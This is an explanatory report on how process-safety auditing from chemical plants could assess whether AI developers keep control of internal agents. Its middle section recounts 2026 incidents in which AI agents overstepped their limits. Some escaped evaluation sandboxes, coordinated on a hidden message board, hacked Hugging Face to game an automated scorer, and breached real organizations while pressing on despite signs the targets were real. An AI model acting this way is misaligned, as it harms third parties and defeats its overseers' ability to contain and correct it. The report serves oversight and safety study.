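# Assessing an AI developer's organizational capacity to keep control of its own agents

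## Internal agents, loss of control and process safety

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use those models heavily in their own work. Much of this use is through internal agents, which are AI systems that a developer runs inside its own company and that can edit code, run commands, launch computing jobs and act on the results. The developer limits what each agent may access. Whether those limits hold depends partly on the model and partly on who at the company approves changes, grants access, responds to alarms and can stop a run. Chemical plants have faced a comparable problem with toxic and flammable substances for much longer, and engineers there have developed a discipline called process safety to manage it.

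### Internal agents and their safeguards

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Agents are clearly a major part of the company's software development, but the figure is self-reported and measures only volume. It doesn't show how much of the most sensitive code Claude wrote or how closely people read it.

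In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modeled a generic frontier developer from public documents. They consider the danger of losing control most acute where agents have permission to change the company's code and infrastructure, and potentially the pipelines that train and evaluate the agents themselves. Anthropic described a similar danger in its April 2026 risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview, where a model that writes a large amount of critical code for a powerful organization might use that position to plant security vulnerabilities or sway decisions. The company rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for its earlier models.

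An internal agent can also be more capable than anything the public can use. On July 15, 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was Model 2, which it ran only internally, as the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* pointed out. Model 2 was slightly stronger overall than the company's Mythos 5 and had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it, and notes that such a system may have different safeguards and permissions from its public counterpart. The term "internal agent" is a little broader than this definition because it also covers a model sold to customers when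 the developer's staff use it to work on the developer's own systems.

Four terms recur in discussions of how developers limit these agents. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment meant to let an agent act without reaching outside machines, files and networks. A permission allows an agent to take a certain kind of action, such as running a command or changing a file, with or without a person's approval each time. A monitor is software, often an AI model, that examines the record of what an agent did and flags suspicious cases. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves under set conditions. Evaluations need their own containment because the agent is acting during them, sometimes on tasks such as cybersecurity exercises.

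Carlucci and colleagues assume that a typical developer runs at least some agents in sandboxes, usually requires a person to approve commands outside a preapproved list, and ordinarily has a person review an agent's code before it enters the codebase. They also assume that automated monitors check the records and that people study a minority of cases in depth. These are modeling assumptions based largely on what Anthropic and OpenAI have published, and the researchers warn against reading them as a description of any particular company.

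### What loss of control means

Researchers and regulators use "loss of control" to mean different things. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compare several definitions in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, reserves the term for a nearly irreversible outcome, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

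Neither is much help for examining a company before anything has gone badly wrong. The definition that Carlucci and colleagues give for internal deployment fits that purpose better. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to a developer's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment processes in time to prevent serious harm to the organization or to society. Constraining an agent means keeping it within its limits, auditing means finding out what it did, reversing means undoing what it did, and halting means stopping it from doing more.

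Timing is an important part of this definition, because a company could have a working off switch and still have lost control in this sense. In one of the researchers' scenarios, staff shut down an agent only after it has produced harmful output, even though no component has failed. The delay arises either because the decision has to go through a slow internal procedure or because the warning sits in a queue before it reaches anyone who can act on it.

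This definition doesn't depend on the agent's motives. An agent that schemes against its developer, an agent that misreads an instruction, and people who gradually stop checking can all bring about the same state. Because almost any sloppy engineering might otherwise seem to qualify, the researchers count ordinary software defects, weak governance and security failures only where these plausibly contribute to the loss of the four abilities. If a permanent AI takeover began with agents inside a developer, the people there would first have to lose the ability to stop those agents in time. The milder state is therefore the one to look for, even for someone who mainly fears a takeover and may find the definition too mild.

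Loss of containment is a smaller and more concrete event than loss of control. In a plant, it means the unplanned release of a hazardous material. At an AI developer, it means that an agent acts outside its assigned environment, as agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic did in incidents the companies have disclosed. A company that loses containment still has control if staff quickly notice, stop the agent and undo what it did, but it may have lost control too if nobody notices for a week.

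### Process safety

Process safety is the discipline of keeping dangerous chemicals inside their pipes and vessels. Process safety management is the system of practices a plant uses to do this, from reviewing the hazards of a proposed change to investigating small leaks. Both differ from personal safety, which concerns individual workers' slips, falls, cuts and burns.

Personal safety and process safety need different evidence. Minor injuries are frequent enough to count, so a manager who buys better boots and handrails can see within a year or so whether the injury rate has dropped. Major releases, fires and explosions are too rare to track this way. A plant can run for decades without one while its defenses decay, and its injury statistics may look excellent throughout. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low injury rate before the explosion in March 2005 that killed 15 people there.

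A hypothetical example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an upset in a reactor causes a release only if three safeguards are all out of order at that moment, and each is independently out of order 1% of the time. One upset in a million then causes a release. If the company cuts its maintenance staff and each safeguard is out of order 10% of the time, one upset in a thousand causes a release. The risk has grown a thousandfold, but a plant with ten upsets a year would still go a century, on average, before its first release. Staff could detect the change much sooner by checking how often the safeguards work.

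The same example shows why investigators of major accidents so often write about organizations. A single worker can open the wrong valve, but if several safeguards are also out of order, someone has usually postponed repairs, approved a change without review, left an alarm unanswered or let a temporary bypass become permanent. People far from the valve often make these decisions, which concern budgets, staffing and authority.

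In the United States, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traces such histories. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 authorized the board, and it began operating in 1998, according to CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*. It investigates chemical accidents, publishes its findings and recommends ways to prevent a recurrence. It cannot enforce those recommendations, and, unlike a regulator, it does not issue citations, as the American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026) explains.

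Some of the board's publications cover a single accident. In September 2026, for example, it reported on a 2025 furnace explosion at Shell's polymer plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. Valves had opened inadvertently and flammable gas had flowed back into the furnace's firebox (gHale, 2026, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*). Shell put the property damage at $95 million. Other publications draw general lessons. The safety bulletin *Management of Change* (2001) uses two incidents from 1998 to argue that plants need a systematic method for reviewing changes, which should cover departures from normal operation as well as planned changes in equipment.

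The board's future is uncertain. The president cannot abolish it alone because it exists by statute (Chemical Facility Security News, *CSB and the 119th Congress*, 2025), but Congress could close it in practice by giving it no money. By January 2026, the White House under President Trump had asked Congress to do that in five budget requests, and Congress had granted none of them (Safety and Health Magazine, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*). The White House again requested no money for fiscal year 2027, but the House Appropriations Committee approved $14 million, the same as for 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*, 2026). On September 2, 2026, Trump signed a stopgap bill (Williams, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*, 2026) that extends current spending through December 11 (The Jerusalem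 Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*). If the board closed, its findings from nearly three decades would remain available, but it would produce no new ones.

### Organizational capacity

One of the board's open investigations shows that an organization can have a safeguard without being able to use it. In July 2025 an inspection contractor examined a chemical tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and found parts of its wall thinner than the calculated safe minimum. The contractor classed the tank as "Not fit for continued service unless corrected" and recommended an internal inspection and repairs. It returned in October 2025 and February 2026 and both times found large portions of the wall still too thin. The mill's owner, Nippon Dynawave Packaging, did not carry out the internal inspection or the repairs, and kept using the tank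 without reducing its load. On May 26, 2026, the tank failed, released roughly 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid and killed 11 people. *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (Rush, 2026) bases this account on an interim update from the board. The board's investigators were still determining the cause, and the thin wall may be only part of it.

Even so, the inspection found a serious defect ten months before the failure, and the contractor stated the result plainly and repeated it. An auditor who asked only whether the mill had a tank inspection program could have concluded that it did, but the mill did not act on the finding. Organizational capacity includes keeping safeguards in working order, noticing when one fails, and responding in time.

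The same gap can exist at an AI developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company extended offline monitoring, in which monitors examine an agent's record after the fact, to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The company was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the ones it had described. Apparently, an employee could still make this mistake, a problem that a list of the company's safeguards would not have revealed. It counts in Anthropic's favor that its staff saw the problem and began to fix it.

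Carlucci and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss regulation. A sufficiently detailed description of a developer's controls could establish that the controls exist and who has authority over them, but not that they remain suited to the agents they are supposed to contain. For that, an auditor would need measurements over time, such as how much agent activity the monitors cover, how long people take to intervene after an alert, and the number and age of accumulated exceptions to the sandbox rules.

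There are good reasons to be cautious about applying safety methods from chemical plants to AI agents. Unlike a chemical, a sufficiently capable agent might learn where its safeguards are weak. The researchers set aside the hazard and operability study, a standard method in the process industries, partly because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent and does not account for an adversary. One of the methods they did use, which traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident, shares part of this weakness. They acknowledge that an agent working to evade its monitors would violate the method's assumptions. They also put the number of catastrophic loss-of-control events so far at zero, so nobody can calculate from past accidents how often a given weakness leads to disaster.

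These objections apply mostly to copying the chemical industry's hazard calculations, and less to asking its questions about organizations. At a chemical plant or an AI developer, whether someone answers an alarm within the hour depends on staffing, authority and habit. And if an agent might search for lapses that a chemical would escape through only by chance, a developer can tolerate fewer lapses than a plant can.

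Process safety auditors divide a plant's management system into elements, such as management of change and incident investigation, and examine each one. Applying this method to an AI developer raises the questions of which organizational features are signs that containment will fail, and whether anyone can check those features when the company itself holds most of the records of alerts, exceptions and interventions.

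## Containment failures that AI developers reported in 2026

Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted on systems outside the limits of a cybersecurity evaluation. In these evaluations, a model tries to break into a target that the testers have set up. Testers usually switch off some of the model's safeguards to measure its full ability, so containment depends mostly on the test environment. The OpenAI case has the most detailed public record, with enough dates to trace what people at the company saw and decided.

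### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI ran many training and evaluation tasks in sandboxes without direct internet access. Agents could still install software through an internal package service, which many sandboxes shared and which had its own internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026, agents repeatedly found weaknesses in this shared infrastructure.

The containment failure at OpenAI began when agents could not complete their tasks. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes the next day, and the service gradually became a message board for agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent taking part in the message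 board and instances of internet access that the company had not allowed.

OpenAI does not name this team or say whether it raised the matter with anyone, and training continued. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began training several research models in May and June, including one that later drove the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents running this model had trained while the message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced the behavior. Failing to act on the May observation may therefore have done more harm than allowing a few weeks of misuse, because the company was apparently training a model to look for such openings.

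On June 27, a security monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. They found that the agents were using the package service to leave messages for one another and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

This advice is more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because an evaluation of hacking ability produces hacking, and an alert traced to one can look like a false alarm. But the responders had also found agents communicating with one another, which was not part of the test. They also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator control of the package service the day before, which was worse. Stopping the run would not necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came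 from evaluations that OpenAI started later. But a closer look on June 27 could have uncovered the administrator access eight days sooner.

A crash finally prompted a full security response. Late on July 4, the volume of agent activity made the package service unavailable, and an alert followed on July 5. This time responders found the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed a login that many sandboxes had shared, and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. A rebuilt service was running early on July 6. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. If the agents had generated less activity, they might have kept their access longer.

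### The restart and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board.

According to both of OpenAI's accounts, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the first message board or understand its significance. Yet the on-call responders had come across it on June 27, and the internal team had seen it almost six weeks before the outage. As a result, the leaders knew that a server had been vulnerable and that their staff had repaired it, but not that the agents had learned to work together. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what conditions they set for it.

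METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research organization Redwood Research investigated what the agents did next. The evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran commands on 41 production workers in Hugging Face's dataset service, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of its computing infrastructure.

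Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. OpenAI's first announcement, on July 21, described "hyperfocused" models going after test solutions (OpenAI, 2026). METR's investigators concluded, more specifically, that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. The company had given very persistent agents a large reasoning budget and a set of tasks that nobody had shown to be solvable. It monitored agents' reasoning during much of its training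 and most of its internal coding, but not during these evaluations.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At that point, nobody at OpenAI appears to have suspected that its own agents were responsible.

A monitoring alert exposed the agents at 12:03 UTC on July 19 by flagging unusual activity involving accounts of the package service. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on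 July 21.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees the message board and disallowed internet access, about May 26 | Alert on July 19 | About 54 days |
| Alert on June 27 | Alert on July 19 | 22 days |
| Agents regain internet access, July 8 | Alert on July 19 | 11 days |
| Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's systems, July 11 | Alert on July 19 | 8 days |
| Alert on July 19 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation | 5 hours 34 minutes |
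| Alert on July 19 | Public disclosure, July 21 | 2 days |

The 11 days are mostly a failure of detection. The 22 days are harder to excuse, because a security tool had worked at the start of that period and people had investigated its findings. After the second alert, they began stopping the same evaluation within hours. By then the service had crashed once and Hugging Face had announced a breach, although OpenAI says its staff saw no connection to the breach on July 19.

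OpenAI took longer to stop all use of the research models. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with this family of models was shut down, but on July 29 they found one more version still in light use and shut that down too. To halt a model, a company has to know everywhere it is running, and OpenAI lacked that knowledge for six days.

### What OpenAI is still reviewing

OpenAI published its technical report and its summary of the incident on the same day. It wrote in the report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary that they "should have". Both describe a continuing review of the processes and working practices that shaped how staff detected and responded to those signals. OpenAI has meanwhile begun to write clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve a restart.

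Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that OpenAI's employees had made safety decisions at every stage, including how to supervise an untested model and how quickly to resume after a partial fix. It added that state attorneys general had already secured commitments from the company about such decisions.

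Outsiders have little evidence for judging those decisions, because almost everything the public knows about the May observation, the June 27 advice and the July 7 restart comes from OpenAI. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine. They concentrated on July 7 to July 13. Their review did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned remedies, and they did not see OpenAI's report before its release. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was working for OpenAI.

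The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This omission makes the organization harder to assess. Readers can calculate delays from the dates, but they cannot tell whether the on-call staff on June 27 lacked information, lacked the authority to stop the run, or judged the risk to be low. Each explanation would call for a different remedy; better alerts, for instance, would not have helped if the staff lacked authority.

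How OpenAI classified the incident may also have mattered. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. A security team will naturally repair a compromised server, but someone who studies model behavior might have asked why the agents had attacked it and whether they would try again after the repair.

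The public record may also be incomplete. On July 28, OpenAI said it had found no other activity by its models of comparable severity or scale. In September, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki forum and that the company had kept this quiet. Even if the wiki case was much less serious, it matters to an assessor, who also needs to know about small losses of containment.

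### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. On July 27 it notified the three organizations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments were involved, though it was still trying to reach one of the organizations when it went public on July 30.

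Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic instructed Claude to find hidden information in a fictional computer network, but the model affected real systems. In the most damaging incident, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software to the public, and 15 real systems ran it before an automatic check removed it about an hour later. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that its target was real and stopped.

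Anthropic wrote in its instructions that Claude had no internet access. The machines were connected because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew this until July. Irregular had built the environment, and apparently nobody at either company had the job of checking that it matched the instructions. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before an evaluation starts is one measure that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. As a failure of organizational capacity, the case is in some ways harder to excuse than OpenAI's, because no agent had to defeat a safeguard. In OpenAI's case, agents found previously unknown flaws in another company's software.

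The incidents were also slow enough for someone to step in. Anthropic later estimated that each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. But the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that a company-wide security effort begun in April had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

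The first of the three incidents took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that their first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either.

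Press accounts differ on how many records Anthropic had to search. In its July post, Anthropic put the number at 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. A run is a single test session in which a model works on a task in a controlled environment while testers log its actions (Fortune, 2026). The number is not a count of all Anthropic's evaluations, or of runs in which Claude actually reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, four of them in the Opus 4.7 case.

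According to Anthropic's chronology, the company had already found all four incidents before it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead attributes the discovery of all four to the wider search.

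Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a company that reviewed a random 1% of those runs would have only about a 6% chance of picking any of the six. Occasional checks are a poor way to find rare failures, even when a reviewer would recognize one immediately. Anthropic's search of the whole set took about a day. The evidence had been in its files since April, and the company started looking two days after a competitor's announcement.

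In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. Its later assessment withdrew part of this judgment. Anthropic's researchers replayed sections of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had been reckless in pursuit of its task. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Both explanations can be true, and a developer that accepts only the operational one will fix the network settings without changing the model.

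Members of Congress pressed Anthropic for more detail about the July 30 disclosures, beginning with an oversight letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. In a follow-up letter, the office called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning". It cited the three months without detection and the timing of the review, and asked the company to commit to publishing a complete timeline, the results of its experiments and METR's findings in full. Anthropic has since included results from the experiments in its assessment. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators. These terms are considerably broader than those METR had at OpenAI, although METR's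 access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

### The AI Security Institute and Irregular

AISI, a government body that tests developers' models, had a similar failure. It started a routine cyber evaluation on July 25 and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI reported that the team contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The institute later identified 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, as quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026).

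After detecting the activity, AISI declared an incident, ended the tests and isolated the affected environments. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that AISI disabled access to the models for all users later the same day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. The agents had been active for three days, compared with 11 at OpenAI. Containment took about one hour, while OpenAI needed more than five hours just to begin stopping runs. The comparison is somewhat favorable to AISI because it had only 122 runs to contain, while OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents. Still, AISI's staff treated an anomaly during a hacking test as a reason to stop, and OpenAI's on-call staff did not do the same on June 27.

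Before the test began, AISI made the mistake of not explaining what the agents could do on the open internet. Its instructions named the networks the agents could attack and listed some systems as off limits. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. Two of the 19 actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI informed OpenAI of them on August 3, six days after detection.

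The same OpenAI post describes another incident at Irregular. On July 29, two days after Anthropic had contacted the firm, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during a test. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. Irregular paused the evaluations and told OpenAI of related incidents involving other developers in the same testing environment. It is preparing a white paper on how to contain such tests.

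Competing developers had relied on the same supplier, so mistakes in its test environments affected more than one of them. Hiring an outside evaluator can make an assessment more independent, but it also moves the agent onto machines the developer does not run. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That seems the right attitude, because the developer decides which models to hand over and which safeguards to switch off.

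### The decisions behind the failures

Most of the decisions in these cases would be familiar to a process safety auditor. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on a rebuilt service two days after finding a serious compromise. In a plant, that would call for a review of the change and a check of the safeguards before startup. Many of its sandboxes had shared one login, and all these evaluations ran with safeguards switched off, so an auditor would ask who had approved each exception and for how long. After the June 27 alert, an auditor would also ask how staff decide which alarms matter and whether the person on call could have stopped the run without asking anyone. The message board that a team noticed in May was a near miss, but the people responsible for incident response never heard about it. When many tests depend on a single package service or outside firm, one fault can defeat the containment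 of all of them at once.

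## What a process safety audit checks and how

Process safety auditors work from written lists of elements. Two American lists, the 14 elements of a federal regulation and the 20 elements of a voluntary scheme, are useful starting points for assessing an AI developer.

### The two lists

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, issued its process safety management standard in February 1992. Congress had called for it in the Clean Air Act Amendments, the same law that authorized the CSB. The standard applies to plants that hold at least a set quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. With some exceptions, it also applies to plants with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one location.

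The government's online text of the standard, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires a plant to first compile *process safety information* on what its chemicals can do, how its equipment is built, and the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. A team uses this information for a *process hazard analysis*, which identifies what could go wrong and what would follow if the safeguards failed. The plant must update the analysis at least every five years. *Operating procedures* explain how to start, run and shut down the process, and assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. *Training* covers those procedures, with a refresher at least every three years. *Employee participation* means consulting the staff and letting them read the hazard analyses. The *contractors* element requires the plant to examine a contractor's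 safety record before hiring it.

*Mechanical integrity* is the inspection, testing and repair of equipment, including alarms and emergency shutdown systems. *Management of change* requires a review before staff alter the process, and a *pre-startup safety review* confirms that a new or significantly modified facility is ready before hazardous chemicals enter it. A *hot work permit* is dated permission for welding or similar work near the process. *Incident investigation* must begin within 48 hours of a catastrophic release or an event that could reasonably have led to one. *Emergency planning and response* covers small and large releases, and *compliance audits* check the other elements. The last element, *trade secrets*, bars a plant from citing commercial secrecy to withhold necessary information from its hazard analysts, investigators or auditors, but the plant may ask them to sign confidentiality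 agreements.

The voluntary scheme comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). The center published it in 2007 as guidance for designing, correcting or improving a plant's safety practices. AIChE's *Risk-Based Process Safety* (2019) divides the 20 elements into four groups:

- Commit to process safety: process safety culture, compliance with standards, process safety competency, workforce involvement, stakeholder outreach.
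- Understand hazards and risks: process knowledge management, hazard identification and risk management.
- Manage risk: operating procedures, safe work practices, asset integrity and reliability, contractor management, training and performance assurance, management of change, operational readiness, conduct of operations, emergency management.
- Learn from experience: incident investigation, measurement and metrics, auditing, management review and continuous improvement.

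Much of this is the OSHA list under broader names. For example, operational readiness includes the pre-startup review, and safe work practices include hot work permits. Most of what CCPS adds concerns the organization's culture, its competence, how it measures its own performance, and whether senior managers review the results. These additions are highly relevant to organizational capacity, but they are harder to audit than something like the date on a welding permit. AIChE's *Short summary of Risk Based Process Safety* defines process safety culture as a positive environment in which employees at all levels are committed to process safety. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a workforce is committed.

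The schemes also differ in how they distribute effort. OSHA's 14 elements apply to every process above the threshold, although the standard lets companies adjust the depth of some work to suit the process. CCPS wants companies to concentrate on the greater hazards. AIChE explains that using the same intensive practices everywhere wastes limited resources. The CCPS approach seems to suit an AI developer better, since its agents range from narrow coding helpers to unreleased models with access to research clusters. But it lets the company decide which agents are low risk, so an auditor has to examine that decision too.

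### Steps of an audit

OSHA's advice on auditing is in a nonmandatory appendix to the standard. The first step is to decide which processes, requirements and period to examine. One knowledgeable person may be enough to audit a small plant, but a large one may need specialists in fields such as instrumentation, maintenance and emergency preparedness. The appendix recommends an audit leader who is impartial toward the facility, but the standard does not require someone from outside the company.

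The team then prepares a protocol, a checklist of questions about each requirement. For example, the standard requires employers to certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate. An auditor might ask for the last three certificates, and then ask the people who signed them what they had compared the procedures with. If they can't answer, they may have signed without checking.

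Auditors rarely have time to read every record, so they take samples. OSHA advises them to choose a sample size during planning that is large enough to give some confidence that the results reflect the whole plant. Auditors should also select the files themselves from a complete log, because managers tend to pick tidy ones.

Interviews show whether people know and use what the documents contain. OSHA recommends talking to staff at every level. An auditor might ask a control-room operator at what pressure they would shut the unit down, and whether they would call anyone first. If the written procedure gives the operator full authority but the operator would wait for a manager, the plant would shut down more slowly than its documents suggest. The auditor can also make field observations, such as comparing a drawing with the actual pipes or watching whether a crew completes its permit before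 it starts welding.

A useful finding includes the requirement, the evidence and the gap. Managers know whom to train if auditors report that "six of 15 operators on this unit have had no refresher in three years," but they can do little with "training needs improvement." OSHA also advises auditors to record what works, so the next team has a baseline.

For each finding, managers then decide on corrective action and set a priority, a deadline, resources and a responsible person. They may decide to do nothing, but they have to explain why. A correction can itself be a change that needs a hazard review, even if it looks minor. Finally, someone has to prove closure, meaning that the deficiency no longer exists. A tracking system can list an item as closed when a manager has only ordered a part, so an auditor should ask for the completed work order and, where possible, inspect the repair.

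An auditor at the Longview mill would have found the inspection reports in order and could have discovered the problem only by asking for the repair records.

### Written, followed and working

Under the standard, the purpose of an audit is to verify that procedures and practices "are adequate and are being followed". An auditor can establish that a procedure is written, that people follow it, and that it works. The auditor can confirm the first by reading the procedure, but checking that people follow it requires evidence from many occasions, including those when following it was inconvenient.

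Audit evidence varies in quality. A manager's assurance is weak evidence because the manager may be describing the procedure rather than what staff actually do. A form that staff completed at the time is better, but people can fill in forms out of habit or after the fact. An automatic log is better still, if the people it covers cannot edit it. The auditor's own observations and tests are usually the strongest evidence, though they cover only a few occasions and people may behave more carefully when an auditor is present.

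The hardest of these to establish is whether a procedure works, because that depends on what would happen in an emergency that may never have occurred. A plant can follow a poor procedure perfectly, and a clean accident record is weak evidence because major releases are rare. Auditors can partly address this problem by testing equipment. For example, a technician can put a relief valve on a test bench and see whether it opens at the right pressure.

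Human judgment is harder to test. An auditor could check the quality of hazard reviews by asking an independent engineer to redo several without seeing the originals, then comparing the hazards found in each version. The auditor could test an emergency shutdown with an unannounced drill, but a drill at ten in the morning with a full crew is poor evidence of how two people on shift would perform at three in the morning.

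In Anthropic's evaluation incidents, a simple test of the equipment could have shown that the instructions to Claude were wrong about internet access. The tester only had to try once to reach an outside address from the test machine.

### Auditing 20 change files

Suppose a plant has logged 400 changes since its last audit, and an auditor draws 20 of the files at random. The auditor's questions about each file closely follow OSHA's rules on what the plant must settle before a change, and on training, documents and startup.

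| Question | Record to examine |
|---|---|
| What is the technical basis for the change? | Change form and engineering calculations |
| Who considered its effects on safety and health? | Hazard review, with names and dates |
| Who authorized it, and when? | Dated approval, compared with the startup date |
| How long may it stay in place? | Expiry date and, for a temporary change, proof that staff restored the original design |
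| Do the procedures and drawings match it? | Revised procedures and piping diagrams |
| Did the affected workers learn about it before startup? | Training records |
| Did the plant need a pre-startup review, and do one? | Signed review and list of unfinished items |

Suppose also that four of the 20 files have no authorization. The best estimate for all 400 files is then 20%, but because the sample is small, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, or roughly 23 to 175 files. That interval is too wide to show whether the plant is doing better or worse than a neighbor with three missing out of 20. The sample is still enough to reject the explanation that missing authorizations are rare slips. If only 5% of the 400 files lacked an authorization, a random sample of 20 would contain four or more of them less than 2% of the time.

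The auditor has to trace each of the four changes and ask who allowed the work to begin, because the gaps alone would not be enough to conclude that any change was dangerous or to tell why the gaps occurred. A supervisor may have approved one change by telephone, and staff may have abandoned another before starting work. If all four took place at night, perhaps nobody with authority was on duty. Four changes from the same department would suggest a problem with its manager.

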